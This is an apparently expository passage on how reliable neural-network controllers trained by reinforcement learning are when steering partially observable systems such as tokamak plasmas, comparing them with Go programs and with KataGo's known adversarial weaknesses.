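# Learned controllers for physical systems that cannot be fully measured: safety and reliability

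## Feedback control, hidden state and the tokamak

A learned controller is software that steers a machine by a rule produced by training, usually a neural network, whereas an ordinary controller follows a rule that an engineer worked out by hand. Researchers have used learned controllers to steer stratospheric balloons and run cooling plants. Degrave, Felici and colleagues reported in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) that one had controlled the magnets of a working fusion experiment. The plasma in such an experiment, a hot, electrically charged gas, is hard to control because it can slip out of position within a few thousandths of a second and the sensors around it reveal only part of its state. On a large machine, losing control of the plasma can melt the wall. Judging how far a learned controller can be relied on under those conditions requires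 some control theory and some knowledge of how fusion machines work.

### Feedback, state and observation

In a feedback loop, a sensor measures a system, a controller turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator (a heater, a valve, a magnet coil) carries out the command. The sensor then measures the system's response, and the cycle repeats. A thermostat does this with a thermometer, a switch and a boiler. With feedback, the designer does not have to predict every disturbance. If someone opens a window, the thermometer reading falls and the boiler comes on. Engineers often combine feedback with feedforward control, in which they use a model to compute commands in advance.

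The commonest feedback rule in industry is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It takes the error e, the difference between the wanted and the measured value, and issues the command

u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

where the three constants are settings that an engineer tunes. The second term adds up past errors and the third tracks how fast the error is changing, so both need earlier readings. Even this old and simple rule has a little memory.

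The controller needs memory because its current observation usually doesn't give it the full state of the system. The state is everything about the system at one moment that affects what it does next. The observation is what the sensors report to the controller, usually only part of the state, and with noise and delay. For example, suppose a camera takes a still picture of a rod balanced on a motorised cart, at a moment when the rod is exactly vertical but still swinging. The cart must drive in the direction of the swing to get back under the rod. The picture looks the same whichever way the rod is swinging, so the controller can't choose the correct command from that picture alone, but it can by comparing two successive pictures. A system is under-observed, or partially observable, when its observations do not determine its state.

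The standard mathematical model here is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the system has a hidden state s. The controller receives an observation o, which has probability O(o|s), and picks an action a. The system then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a), and a reward r, a single number, scores the result. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action; earlier history adds nothing once the state is known. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written π. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, write the goal as finding the policy that maximises

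E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here E is the average over everything random in the process. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later rewards less weight. Degrave's group used γ = 0.99 with a time step of 0.1 ms, so a reward 10 ms ahead counted about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

This objective is an average, which is a weakness for safety. A constraint is a limit that the system must not cross, such as a maximum coil current. The objective accounts for a constraint only if someone adds a penalty for violating it, and even then a policy can score well while occasionally crossing the limit, if gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

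### Why the controller needs memory or an estimate

With a hidden state, the best action generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions. That history grows without end, but *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) sets out the classical way to compress it without losing anything useful. The controller keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each action and observation:

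b′(s′) = η · O(o|s′) · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) · b(s)

The sum applies the system's dynamics to the old belief. The factor O raises the probability of states that fit the new reading, and η rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose the rod is equally likely to be falling left or right, and a poor camera reports the direction correctly 80 per cent of the time. One report of "left" raises the probability of left from 0.5 to 0.8. If the camera's errors are independent, a second report of "left" raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.985. But the rod keeps falling while the controller waits for more reports, so anyone designing a controller for an unstable system that cannot be fully measured has to balance certainty against time.

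According to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), a shorter summary can replace the full belief if it yields the same probabilities for the current state as the complete history does, and if the controller can update it from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. For linear systems with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, an average and a measure of spread are enough, and a Kalman filter computes both with little computation. Exact beliefs become impractical to compute outside such special cases, and *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls them computationally intractable for any reasonably sized problem.

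Designers can therefore give the policy a limited memory instead, though *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) warns that the result may fall short of the best possible policy. The same survey describes a small example in which the best policy needs either memory or some randomness in its actions. Designers can also train a neural network to form its own summary of past observations. This often works, but it is hard to tell from inspecting the trained network whether its summary would pass the 2011 test.

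### Reinforcement learning and the simulator

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts and collects rewards, and the training algorithm makes actions with better results more likely. Degrave's and Tracey's groups both used actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actor. Only the actor runs on the real machine, where it has to produce each action within the control period. The critic can therefore be larger and slower, and it can have a memory that the actor lacks.

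An untrained policy issues more or less random commands, which are too risky to try on an expensive machine, so it is trained in a simulator, a program that computes how the system would respond. The simulation gap is the difference between that program (or a model learned from data) and the real system. Because of this gap, a policy may come to depend on an error in the simulator, or it may meet conditions on the real machine that never came up in training. To narrow the gap, Degrave and colleagues added realistic noise and delays, and drew uncertain properties of the plasma at random for each simulated run. They withheld these values from the policy because no sensor on the real machine measures them directly. In the terms of the decision process, they made the unknown physics part of the hidden state and trained a policy to cope with the whole range, though this method covers only the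 uncertainties they thought to vary.

### How a tokamak works

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. One run is called a shot, and on present research machines it typically lasts seconds. *What is a tokamak?*, a guide from ITER, the international project building the world's largest tokamak in southern France, gives fusion temperatures of 150 to 300 million °C. No wall survives contact with much plasma that hot, so the magnets have to keep the plasma away from the wall.

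ITER's *Magnets* describes the several sets of coils in the new machine. Eighteen D-shaped coils around the chamber produce the main field, which runs the long way round the ring and confines the particles. Six large horizontal rings shape the plasma and keep it off the walls. The central solenoid, a tall coil in the hole of the ring, works like one half of a transformer. Its changing field drives a current of 15 million amperes (15 MA) through the plasma for 300 to 500 seconds. This current produces its own magnetic field, which is also needed to confine the plasma in a tokamak. Two smaller copper coils inside the chamber make fast vertical corrections. Microwaves and beams of neutral atoms supply further heat.

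Plasma physicists use the word "diagnostics" for both the sensors and the quantities computed from sensor signals. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) lists the signals and actuators available during a shot on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Their speeds differ widely, as a selection shows. The time given for a measurement is the interval between new processed values, and the time for an actuator is roughly how long a command takes to affect the plasma.

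| Quantity | Instrument or actuator | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma shape (measured) | Equilibrium reconstruction from magnetic sensors | under 1 ms |
| Average density (measured) | Laser interferometer | 1 ms |
| Current profile (measured) | Motional Stark effect | 10 ms |
| Electron temperature and density profiles (measured) | Laser scattering | 20 ms |
| Ion temperature and rotation profiles (measured) | Light from charge exchange | 20 ms |
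| Gas supply (commanded) | Valves | 1 ms |
| Beam heating (commanded) | Neutral beams | 10 ms |
| Microwave aim (commanded) | Steerable mirrors | 100 ms |

A profile shows how a quantity varies from the centre of the plasma to its edge. A controller that regulates temperature gets a new profile every 20 ms. According to the same work, the plasma can lose its vertical position in as little as about a millisecond, so controlling that position needs a separate loop.

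### Working out the plasma from outside it

No instrument on a tokamak reads off the plasma's shape. Probes and wire loops around the chamber measure the magnetic field and flux at a few dozen points, and equilibrium reconstruction computes the shape and the internal magnetic field from those measurements. It assumes that the magnetic force balances the pressure everywhere in the plasma. For a plasma that is the same all the way round the ring, this balance reduces to the Grad–Shafranov equation:

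Δ*ψ = −μ₀R²·p′(ψ) − f·f′(ψ)

The unknown ψ is the magnetic flux. Its contour lines trace the nested surfaces on which the field lines lie, and the outermost closed contour is the edge of the plasma. R is the distance from the machine's central axis, p the pressure, f a measure of the field around the ring, μ₀ a physical constant and Δ* a differential operator. The functions p′ and ff′ are also unknown. A reconstruction code adjusts them until the field it computes at the sensors matches the measured field as closely as possible.

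Reconstruction locates the plasma's edge well. *First equilibrium reconstruction for ITER with the code NICE* (2021) reports that magnetic measurements are enough to find the edge and the averaged current profile. On TCV, the Swiss tokamak that Degrave's group used, the reconstructed edge typically agrees with the edge in camera images to within 1 cm.

For the plasma's interior, magnetic measurements identify only the total current and the sum βₚ + lᵢ/2, according to *Reconstruction of the equilibrium of the plasma in a Tokamak* (2009). Here βₚ compares the plasma's pressure with the magnetic pressure, and lᵢ rises as the current concentrates towards the centre. A plasma with βₚ = 0.4 and lᵢ = 1.2 has the same sum as one with βₚ = 0.6 and lᵢ = 0.8. The second has 50% more pressure and a flatter current profile, but the magnetic readings would be nearly the same. The problem is ill-posed,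 meaning that a small error in the readings can produce a large error in the reconstruction. The 2009 paper also notes that laser measurements of density and of the rotation of polarised light have improved the reconstruction considerably. *Simultaneous kinetic profile and magnetic equilibrium inference with Bayesian integrated data analysis* (2025) again found that magnetic sensors alone reveal little about the core.

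A controller that only has to hold the plasma's outline can thus work with magnetic sensors alone. One that has to control temperature or avoid instabilities deep inside the plasma needs other diagnostics or has to infer what they would show. Conventional systems run a reconstruction during the shot and feed the estimated shape to the controller. Degrave's policy took in the raw magnetic readings, and the group ran the reconstruction afterwards to measure the policy's performance. The shape errors reported in such experiments are therefore measured against an estimate of the shape, which is good at the plasma's edge.

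### How fast an error grows

Fusion researchers prefer plasmas that are taller than they are wide because they keep their heat better. The coils that stretch the plasma pull it upwards and downwards at once. If the plasma drifts up a little, the upward pull strengthens and the downward pull weakens, so the drift accelerates. The motion induces currents in the metal chamber, which slow the drift but do not stop it.

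In their most elongated plasma on TCV, Degrave and colleagues stabilised a vertical instability with a growth rate of about 1,400 per second, using a controller that acted every 0.1 ms. Left alone, a small displacement z₀ grows as

z(t) = z₀ · e^(1400·t)

with t in seconds. Over one control step the exponent is 0.14 and the displacement grows by a factor of 1.15. After 1 ms the factor is about 4, and after 5 ms it is about 1,100.

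This linear estimate assumes that the growth rate stays constant however far the plasma has moved. Degrave's group computed the rate from a linearised version of the simulator's equations, which holds for small displacements. At that rate, a drift of 1 mm would grow to 1.1 m in 5 ms. The chamber is 1.5 m high, so the formula must fail well before then. It describes the first millisecond or so, when a correction is still possible.

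Delay uses up that time quickly. Suppose a toy controller subtracts, at each step, a fixed multiple c of the displacement it last measured. With a fresh reading, the displacement after one step is (1.15 − c) times the old one, so it shrinks for any c between 0.15 and 2.15. If the reading is one step old, the upper limit falls from 2.15 to 1. If it is seven steps (0.7 ms) old, no value of c works. A controller that stores its own recent commands can do better, since it can compute where those commands will have moved the plasma by the time the next one takes effect. This need for memory comes from the delay alone, not from the plasma's interior. On TCV, signal processing and logging took half of each 0.1 ms cycle, which left 0.05 ms for the network.

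Larger tokamaks give a controller more time to respond, but the damage is worse if control fails. ITER's plasma moves slowly enough that Artola, Redl and colleagues (2026), in *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events*, had to speed up the slow processes in their simulation by a factor of 60 to finish the computation.

### What a disruption does

A disruption is a sudden loss of plasma confinement. *Reconstruction of electromagnetic loads during disruptions in ITER* (Villone, Isernia and colleagues, 2026) describes disruptions as "practically inevitable" in tokamaks, since a chain of events can trigger one even in a well-chosen operating regime. When the cause is a loss of vertical control, the plasma first moves up or down exponentially, then loses its heat in the thermal quench. The cold plasma has a much higher electrical resistance, so its current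 dies away in the current quench. The changing current induces eddy currents in the surrounding metal, and where plasma touches the wall, halo currents flow directly from it into the structure. The tokamak's strong magnetic field exerts a force on whatever carries these currents.

ITER is expected to store at least ten times as much energy as present devices. Jachmich, Lehnen and colleagues (2025), in *ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy*, give about 350 MJ of heat for a full-performance plasma at 15 MA, and about 400 MJ of magnetic energy. Votta, Artola and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models*, assume that the thermal quench lasts 1 to 3 ms. Losing 350 MJ over even 3 ms means an average power of more than 100 gigawatts. They write that the current quench must take between 50 and 150 ms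 to keep the forces on the structure within limits.

JET, a British tokamak, has already shown the effect on a smaller scale. In one shot at 2.2 MA, a loss of vertical stability melted part of the beryllium wall and released visible droplets. Artola and colleagues reproduced that melting in simulation, as well as the lack of melting in a weaker shot. They then applied the method to ITER's planned tungsten wall, which melts at a far higher temperature. In that simulation, an unmitigated vertical event at 15 MA melted exposed panel edges for several tens of milliseconds and did little to the main surfaces. The result is only partly reassuring because the simulated plasma held just 25 MJ of heat, although it released 637 MJ of magnetic energy onto the wall, more than the 400 MJ in the mitigation plan. Losing vertical control of a plasma with the full 350 MJ of heat, without mitigation, could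 be considerably worse, though the group expects that to be extremely rare.

Runaway electrons are the greater worry. The collapsing current sets up an electric field that can accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light. *Thermal resilience of the ITER tungsten first wall to runaway electron impact* (Ratynskaia, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2025) cites possible beams of up to 10 MA in ITER, while Votta's group works with a limit of 0.15 MA. A runaway beam deposits its energy inside the armour and can cause deep melting, explosions and leaks from the cooling channels. In April 2025, in the first controlled experiment of this kind on tungsten, a tile in the French tokamak WEST exploded and threw out a cloud of debris.

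ITER's main defence against disruptions is a set of 27 injectors that fire shattered pellets of frozen hydrogen and neon into the plasma, to radiate its energy away before the wall takes the full load. Jachmich and colleagues give a response time of about 17 ms from the trigger, so the defence depends on a warning that comes at least that early. In Votta and colleagues' simulations of plasmas of deuterium and tritium, the fuel for fusion power, injection typically failed to keep the runaway current within the limit, although one scenario was theoretically workable. ITER will have a temporary wall when it first experiences disruptions, which Pitts, Loarte and colleagues, in *Plasma-wall interaction impact of the ITER re-baseline*, describe as a way to learn without risking the final water-cooled panels.

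Degrave's group trained its policies to stay away from conditions that lead to disruptions, but said this training provides no guarantees. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommended a separate protection layer during experiments, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

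## What a Go program has that a plasma controller lacks

DeepMind presented its tokamak results in February 2022, six years after one of its programs beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Jonas Buchli, a DeepMind researcher, told reporters that a plasma, unlike a game of Go, offers no discrete choices. Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* quoted him as saying there are "an infinite amount of possibilities". In the WIRED article *DeepMind Has Trained an AI to Control Nuclear Fusion*, Katwala called plasma an "under-observed system".

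A plasma can be measured continuously. The controller on TCV received 92 magnetic and current readings 10,000 times a second, according to Tracey and colleagues. The plasma is still under-observed, because its shape and interior have to be inferred from those readings.

Both remarks are true, but they leave out most of what makes Go easier. Knowing how a Go program works helps explain the rest.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns and searches

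*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone. Its single neural network takes the board position and recent history as input. It outputs a probability p for each possible move and a number v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

Before each move the program looks ahead with a method called Monte-Carlo tree search. In training it ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the largest value of

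Q + k·P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor k is the same for every move from a given position. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.2, and the search has tried A five times and B never. The second term is then 0.6k/6 = 0.1k for A and 0.2k for B, so the next simulation tries B unless A's average is high enough to make up the difference. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. When the search ends, the program picks its real move with probabilities π that favour the moves it tried most.

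For training, the program plays both sides. It stores each position with the search probabilities π and the eventual winner z, and then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the next round of search starts from a better network. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then used nearly the same method, called AlphaZero, to reach a superhuman level in chess and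 shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

### What a plasma offers instead

A Go program can be given the full state of the game. This includes more than the stones on the board because the rules forbid certain repetitions of earlier positions, which is one reason to also feed the network a short, exact history. A plasma controller has to infer part of the state from noisy readings. Tracey and colleagues varied three hidden properties between simulated runs: the plasma's electrical resistivity, its pressure relative to the magnetic field, and the twist of the field lines at its centre. All three stayed constant within a run, but in a real shot they can change as the plasma heats up, so a policy trained on fixed values may have to track changing ones.

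AlphaGo Zero also has an exact model of what each move does, so when it searches thirty moves ahead, it reaches the position those moves would really produce. A plasma simulator is only approximate, and in an unstable system its errors grow. In the most elongated plasma on TCV, an uncorrected error in the predicted position would grow about 67-fold over thirty control steps, so looking far ahead is much less useful.

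Go allows at most 362 moves: one of the 361 points, or a pass. Silver and Hubert's group suggest that this simple set of actions may help a neural network learn the game. The TCV controller sets 19 voltages at every step. Even if each coil had only three settings, there would be 3¹⁹ combinations, or about 1.2 billion, far too many to try one at a time. Still, Buchli's infinity is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because programs can't list every position in Go either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. Continuity also has an advantage. Placing a Go stone one point to the left may lose the game, but two nearly equal voltages have nearly the same effect over a short time, so a network can output the voltages directly and training can adjust them slightly in the better direction.

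The position in Go also stays fixed while the program computes its move, and this matters more than any difference in counting. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program. A plasma controller on TCV is like the network without search. It has 0.05 ms to compute its commands, whereas one of AlphaGo Zero's training searches took about 0.4 seconds, or 4,000 of the controller's 0.1 ms control periods. Any foresight the controller has must already be in its weights when the shot begins.

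Self-play gives a Go program as much practice as computing time allows, always against an opponent of its own strength. A plasma controller has no opponent that improves alongside it. It practises in a simulator, against disturbances that its designers choose, and Tracey and colleagues note that even simple plasma simulators need far more computation than those usually used in reinforcement learning. They ran 1,000 copies of the simulator at once and relaxed its numerical tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. The looser tolerance made training two to three times faster and, in simulation, hardly changed the quality of control.

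The rules of Go also settle who won, and the program's only reward is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*, the announcement of the 2022 work, describes two aims, keeping the plasma steady and sculpting it accurately into different shapes. Someone has to decide how much a centimetre of shape error counts relative to an error in the current, and training pushes the policy toward whatever the resulting formula rewards. The formula can use the plasma's true shape in the simulator, but on the real machine nobody knows that shape, and the controller receives no reward.

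Each of the 4.9 million training games ended in a loss for one side, and those losses did no damage. Losing a simulated plasma is just as harmless, but losing a real one often does harm, so there are few real failures to check the simulator against. Tracey and colleagues mention that a reward can steer the policy away from conditions that the simulator models badly. That is sensible, but it also gives the policy little practice in those conditions, and a disturbance may still push the plasma into them.

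### Games with hidden cards and running clocks

Programs can play poker well, which suggests that hidden state is not the main obstacle. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker, a result that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2018. It relied on counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself and works out, for each decision, how much better each alternative would have done on average over the cards the opponent might hold. It then shifts probability towards the alternatives that would have improved the result most. A learned program has also reached expert level in Stratego, where each player hides the ranks of the pieces, although Wang and colleagues put the game tree at 10¹⁷⁵ times the size of Go's. In 2019 a DeepMind program reached the top league of human players in StarCraft, where players see only the parts of the map near their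 own units and buildings, and the battle goes on while they decide.

So learning can work despite hidden information or time pressure. But these games share most of Go's other advantages. In Texas hold'em, the opponent's two cards are one of 1,225 possible pairs, and the program knows the exact odds of each deal. The hidden part of a plasma includes whole profiles of temperature and current, and no set of rules gives their probabilities. A StarCraft program trains in the game itself, so there is no simulation gap. Tracey and colleagues describe the famous early successes of reinforcement learning as confined to simulated systems such as StarCraft or highly structured ones such as Go.

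### What complexity theory can and cannot rank

Planning is harder in the worst case when a controller cannot see the full state, though this does not settle the comparison with Go. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a partially observable Markov decision process over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The same problem takes only polynomial time when the controller can see the state. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that the problem becomes undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy does better than a given threshold.

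But Go is also very hard by this measure. John Robson showed in 1983 that Go on an n × n board, under a common version of the rules, is EXPTIME-complete, which means that solving it provably takes exponential time. The two results also measure size differently. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis counted every state of the process, while Robson used the size of the board, and a board with n² points has exponentially many possible positions.

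These theorems all concern the worst case in an infinite family of problems, including artificial ones built to be hard, but a tokamak is one machine, and its physics is fairly smooth. A shot is also finite, and two seconds at 10,000 commands a second is 20,000 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Degrave's group used, rewards more than 1,000 steps ahead carry about 0.004 per cent of the total weight, so an approximate answer can ignore them. The hardness results rule out a general method that solves every partially observable problem exactly and quickly, but they don't show that plasma control is harder than Go.

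### An exact solution with no safety margin

There is even a well-known class of problems with hidden state, noise and infinitely many possible actions that engineers can solve exactly. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the state x, the command u and the reading y obey

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w and y = Cx + v

where A, B and C are known matrices and w and v are Gaussian noise. The aim is to minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises both deviations and effort. The best controller has two parts. A Kalman filter computes an estimate x̂ of the state from the readings and past commands, and a feedback rule u = −Lx̂ then treats the estimate as if it were the truth. Engineers can design the parts separately, by solving one matrix equation for each, and the combination is still optimal. For a system of modest size this takes a computer a fraction of a second.

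The trouble comes when the model is slightly wrong. If the controller could see the whole state, the same kind of design would be very tolerant: it would remain stable with an actuator half again as strong as the model assumes, or ten times as strong, or only a little over half as strong. Engineers wanted to know whether any such guarantee survived once the Kalman filter was in the loop. In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, proved that none does. His example has just two state variables:

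dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1, and the disturbance w has intensity σ. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Solving the two equations gives a feedback gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) and a filter gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Suppose the real actuator is m times as strong as in the model, while the filter still predicts the effect of each command with m = 1. Doyle found that the equation governing the stability of the whole loop has the constant term 1 + (1 − m)df, which must be positive for the loop to be stable. The loop is therefore unstable whenever m exceeds 1 + 1/(df).

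With q = σ = 1, both gains are about 4.24, and an actuator 6 per cent too strong makes the system unstable. With q = σ = 10,000, both gains are about 102, and the system becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.01 per cent too strong or about 1 per cent too weak. Raising q and σ further can make the margin arbitrarily small. Someone who wants tight control and expects large disturbances would choose high values, and Doyle remarked that control engineers often regarded such changes as ways to make a design less sensitive.

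An engineer can often recover much of the margin by designing the filter for partly fictitious noise, so not every LQG controller is fragile. The change makes performance somewhat worse on paper. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) warn that a controller of this type may work very well when the system's gain is 1 but be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1. They advise students to use the time the method saves to check the result.

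Doyle's proof concerns linear controllers, and proofs about neural networks are a separate, harder problem. Still, a policy trained on sensor readings must also form some estimate of the hidden state, and his example shows that a controller can be exactly optimal in its simulator yet have almost no tolerance for an error in that simulator. Training over a range of plasma properties, as Degrave's group did, should add some tolerance, but only within that range.

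### How KataGo loses

A Go program has the real rules of the game, so there is no model error. Wang and colleagues tested whether a program that plays far better than any human is also dependable. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and trained a second program, the attacker, purely to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network about any position, but it could not see the weights.

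Their first attacker used 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The group then blocked such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained another, with about 14 per cent of KataGo's compute, which exploits a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

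The attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. One member of the group, a Go expert, learned its method from its games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary play, a human would not give KataGo a head start. When Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat a newer KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, he received a head start of two stones, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported.

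From December 2022, KataGo's developer began some of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the improved versions and built two more defences. One put KataGo through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. The other replaced its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same research, adds one result at a higher search setting. In the table, a visit is roughly one simulation in KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues consider KataGo already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move.

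| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| None (2022) | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
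| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. It does show that more search helps but doesn't solve the problem, because at 10 million visits a move can take over an hour on a good home computer. Each defence worked against the attacks used in its training but failed against new variants that a human would find no harder to answer. KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the attack on the transformer was still the ring attack.

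One of the new attackers used a different method to win 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the ban on repetition stopped KataGo from capturing one in return. KataGo had trained under that ban, and its network received an input marking the moves that the ban made illegal.

A different network design may do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the estimated chance of a successful ring attack from 70 to 24 per cent. But they measured this on 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker against their network. KataGo's other defences also did well against old attacks, so this is weak evidence that the design solves the problem.

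A plasma doesn't search for its controller's weaknesses, so these win rates don't show how often a tokamak controller would fail. It is more relevant that years of ordinary use had not exposed the flaw before a deliberate search found it. By 2022, KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor, and enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Learned tokamak controllers have a far shorter record on real machines, and a deliberate search for their failures would have to run mostly in a simulator, whose weak spots may not match those of the plasma.

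## Shaping plasma with magnetic coils: TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U

Degrave and colleagues used a single neural network to drive all 19 of TCV's control coils. The network received 92 measurements (34 of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field and 20 of coil currents), along with the plasma shape and current that the operators wanted. The group trained it entirely in a simulator, then ran it on the machine without changing its weights.

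The network replaced a layered design in which an engineer first computes the coil currents and voltages that should produce the desired plasma. Separate PID loops then correct the vertical position, radial position and total current, and the engineer has to keep them from disturbing one another. An outer loop adjusts the shape, using an equilibrium reconstruction that runs during the shot. This usually works well, but the loops rely on models linearised around particular plasmas, so a new shape requires substantial new design work. A conventional controller still creates the plasma and holds it until the network takes over at a fixed time.

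Training the controller on TCV itself was not feasible. According to DeepMind, TCV can sustain plasma for at most three seconds per shot, then needs 15 minutes to cool and reset. Even running around the clock, it would produce less than five minutes of plasma a day, and several research groups share the machine.

### A simulator with a simplified plasma

The simulator, FGE, models the coils and the metal chamber as electrical circuits that induce voltages in each other and in the plasma. At every step it solves the Grad–Shafranov equation, so the simulated plasma is always in force balance. The total plasma current follows a single circuit equation with one resistance and one inductance.

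FGE does not model how heat and current spread through the plasma. It describes the pressure and current profiles with simple polynomials. Three quantities determine these polynomials: the total current, the pressure relative to the magnetic field, and the twist of the field lines at the centre, which governs how strongly the current peaks there. FGE also assumes that the plasma is the same all the way round the ring, so it cannot represent instabilities that break this symmetry.

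Randomly varying the plasma's resistance and the two profile numbers accounts for part of what the model leaves out. The group drew each value from a log-uniform distribution, in which a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4, within a range taken from earlier experiments. Besides the noise and delays, they gave the power supplies a fixed bias and a random offset that changed with each run. The policy has to use one rule for all these conditions.

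### A small actor and a critic with memory

The actor had to finish its computation in 0.05 ms, so the group kept it small, at 266,280 parameters, and gave it no memory. The voltages it sets depend only on the latest readings and targets, which is surprising for a system that cannot be fully measured. One likely reason it works is that the current in a coil builds up from the voltages applied to it, so the coil currents contain some information about the recent past.

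The critic, which runs only in training, had 718,337 parameters and a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries an internal summary from one step to the next. Degrave and colleagues tested in simulation whether the critic's size or its memory mattered. A memoryless critic about as small as the actor trained a clearly worse policy. Memoryless critics with 926,209 and 3,425,281 parameters still trained worse policies than the critic with memory, although the larger one had nearly five times as many parameters.

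This is because the sensor readings don't capture the plasma's full state. The same readings can occur with different plasma resistances, or when an earlier command has yet to take effect. A critic without memory has to give all these cases the same value, so it provides a less precise training signal to the actor. A critic with memory can use the plasma's recent responses to tell the cases apart. The actor never gets this information directly, but it learns from the critic's more accurate estimates.

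Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and generally took one to three days. Each simulated run lasted at most one second and began with a plasma reconstructed from an earlier TCV shot at the moment of handover.

### Teaching the limits

The reward combined several objectives, such as the distance of the plasma's edge from its target and the error in the current. Each objective received a score between 0 and 1, and the combined reward gave the most weight to the one with the worst score. To teach the policy to stay within limits, such as the maximum coil current, the group stopped any simulated run that crossed one and gave the policy a large negative reward.

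They also used rewards and early termination to keep the policy away from plasma conditions that FGE is known to represent badly, a technique they called "learned-region avoidance".

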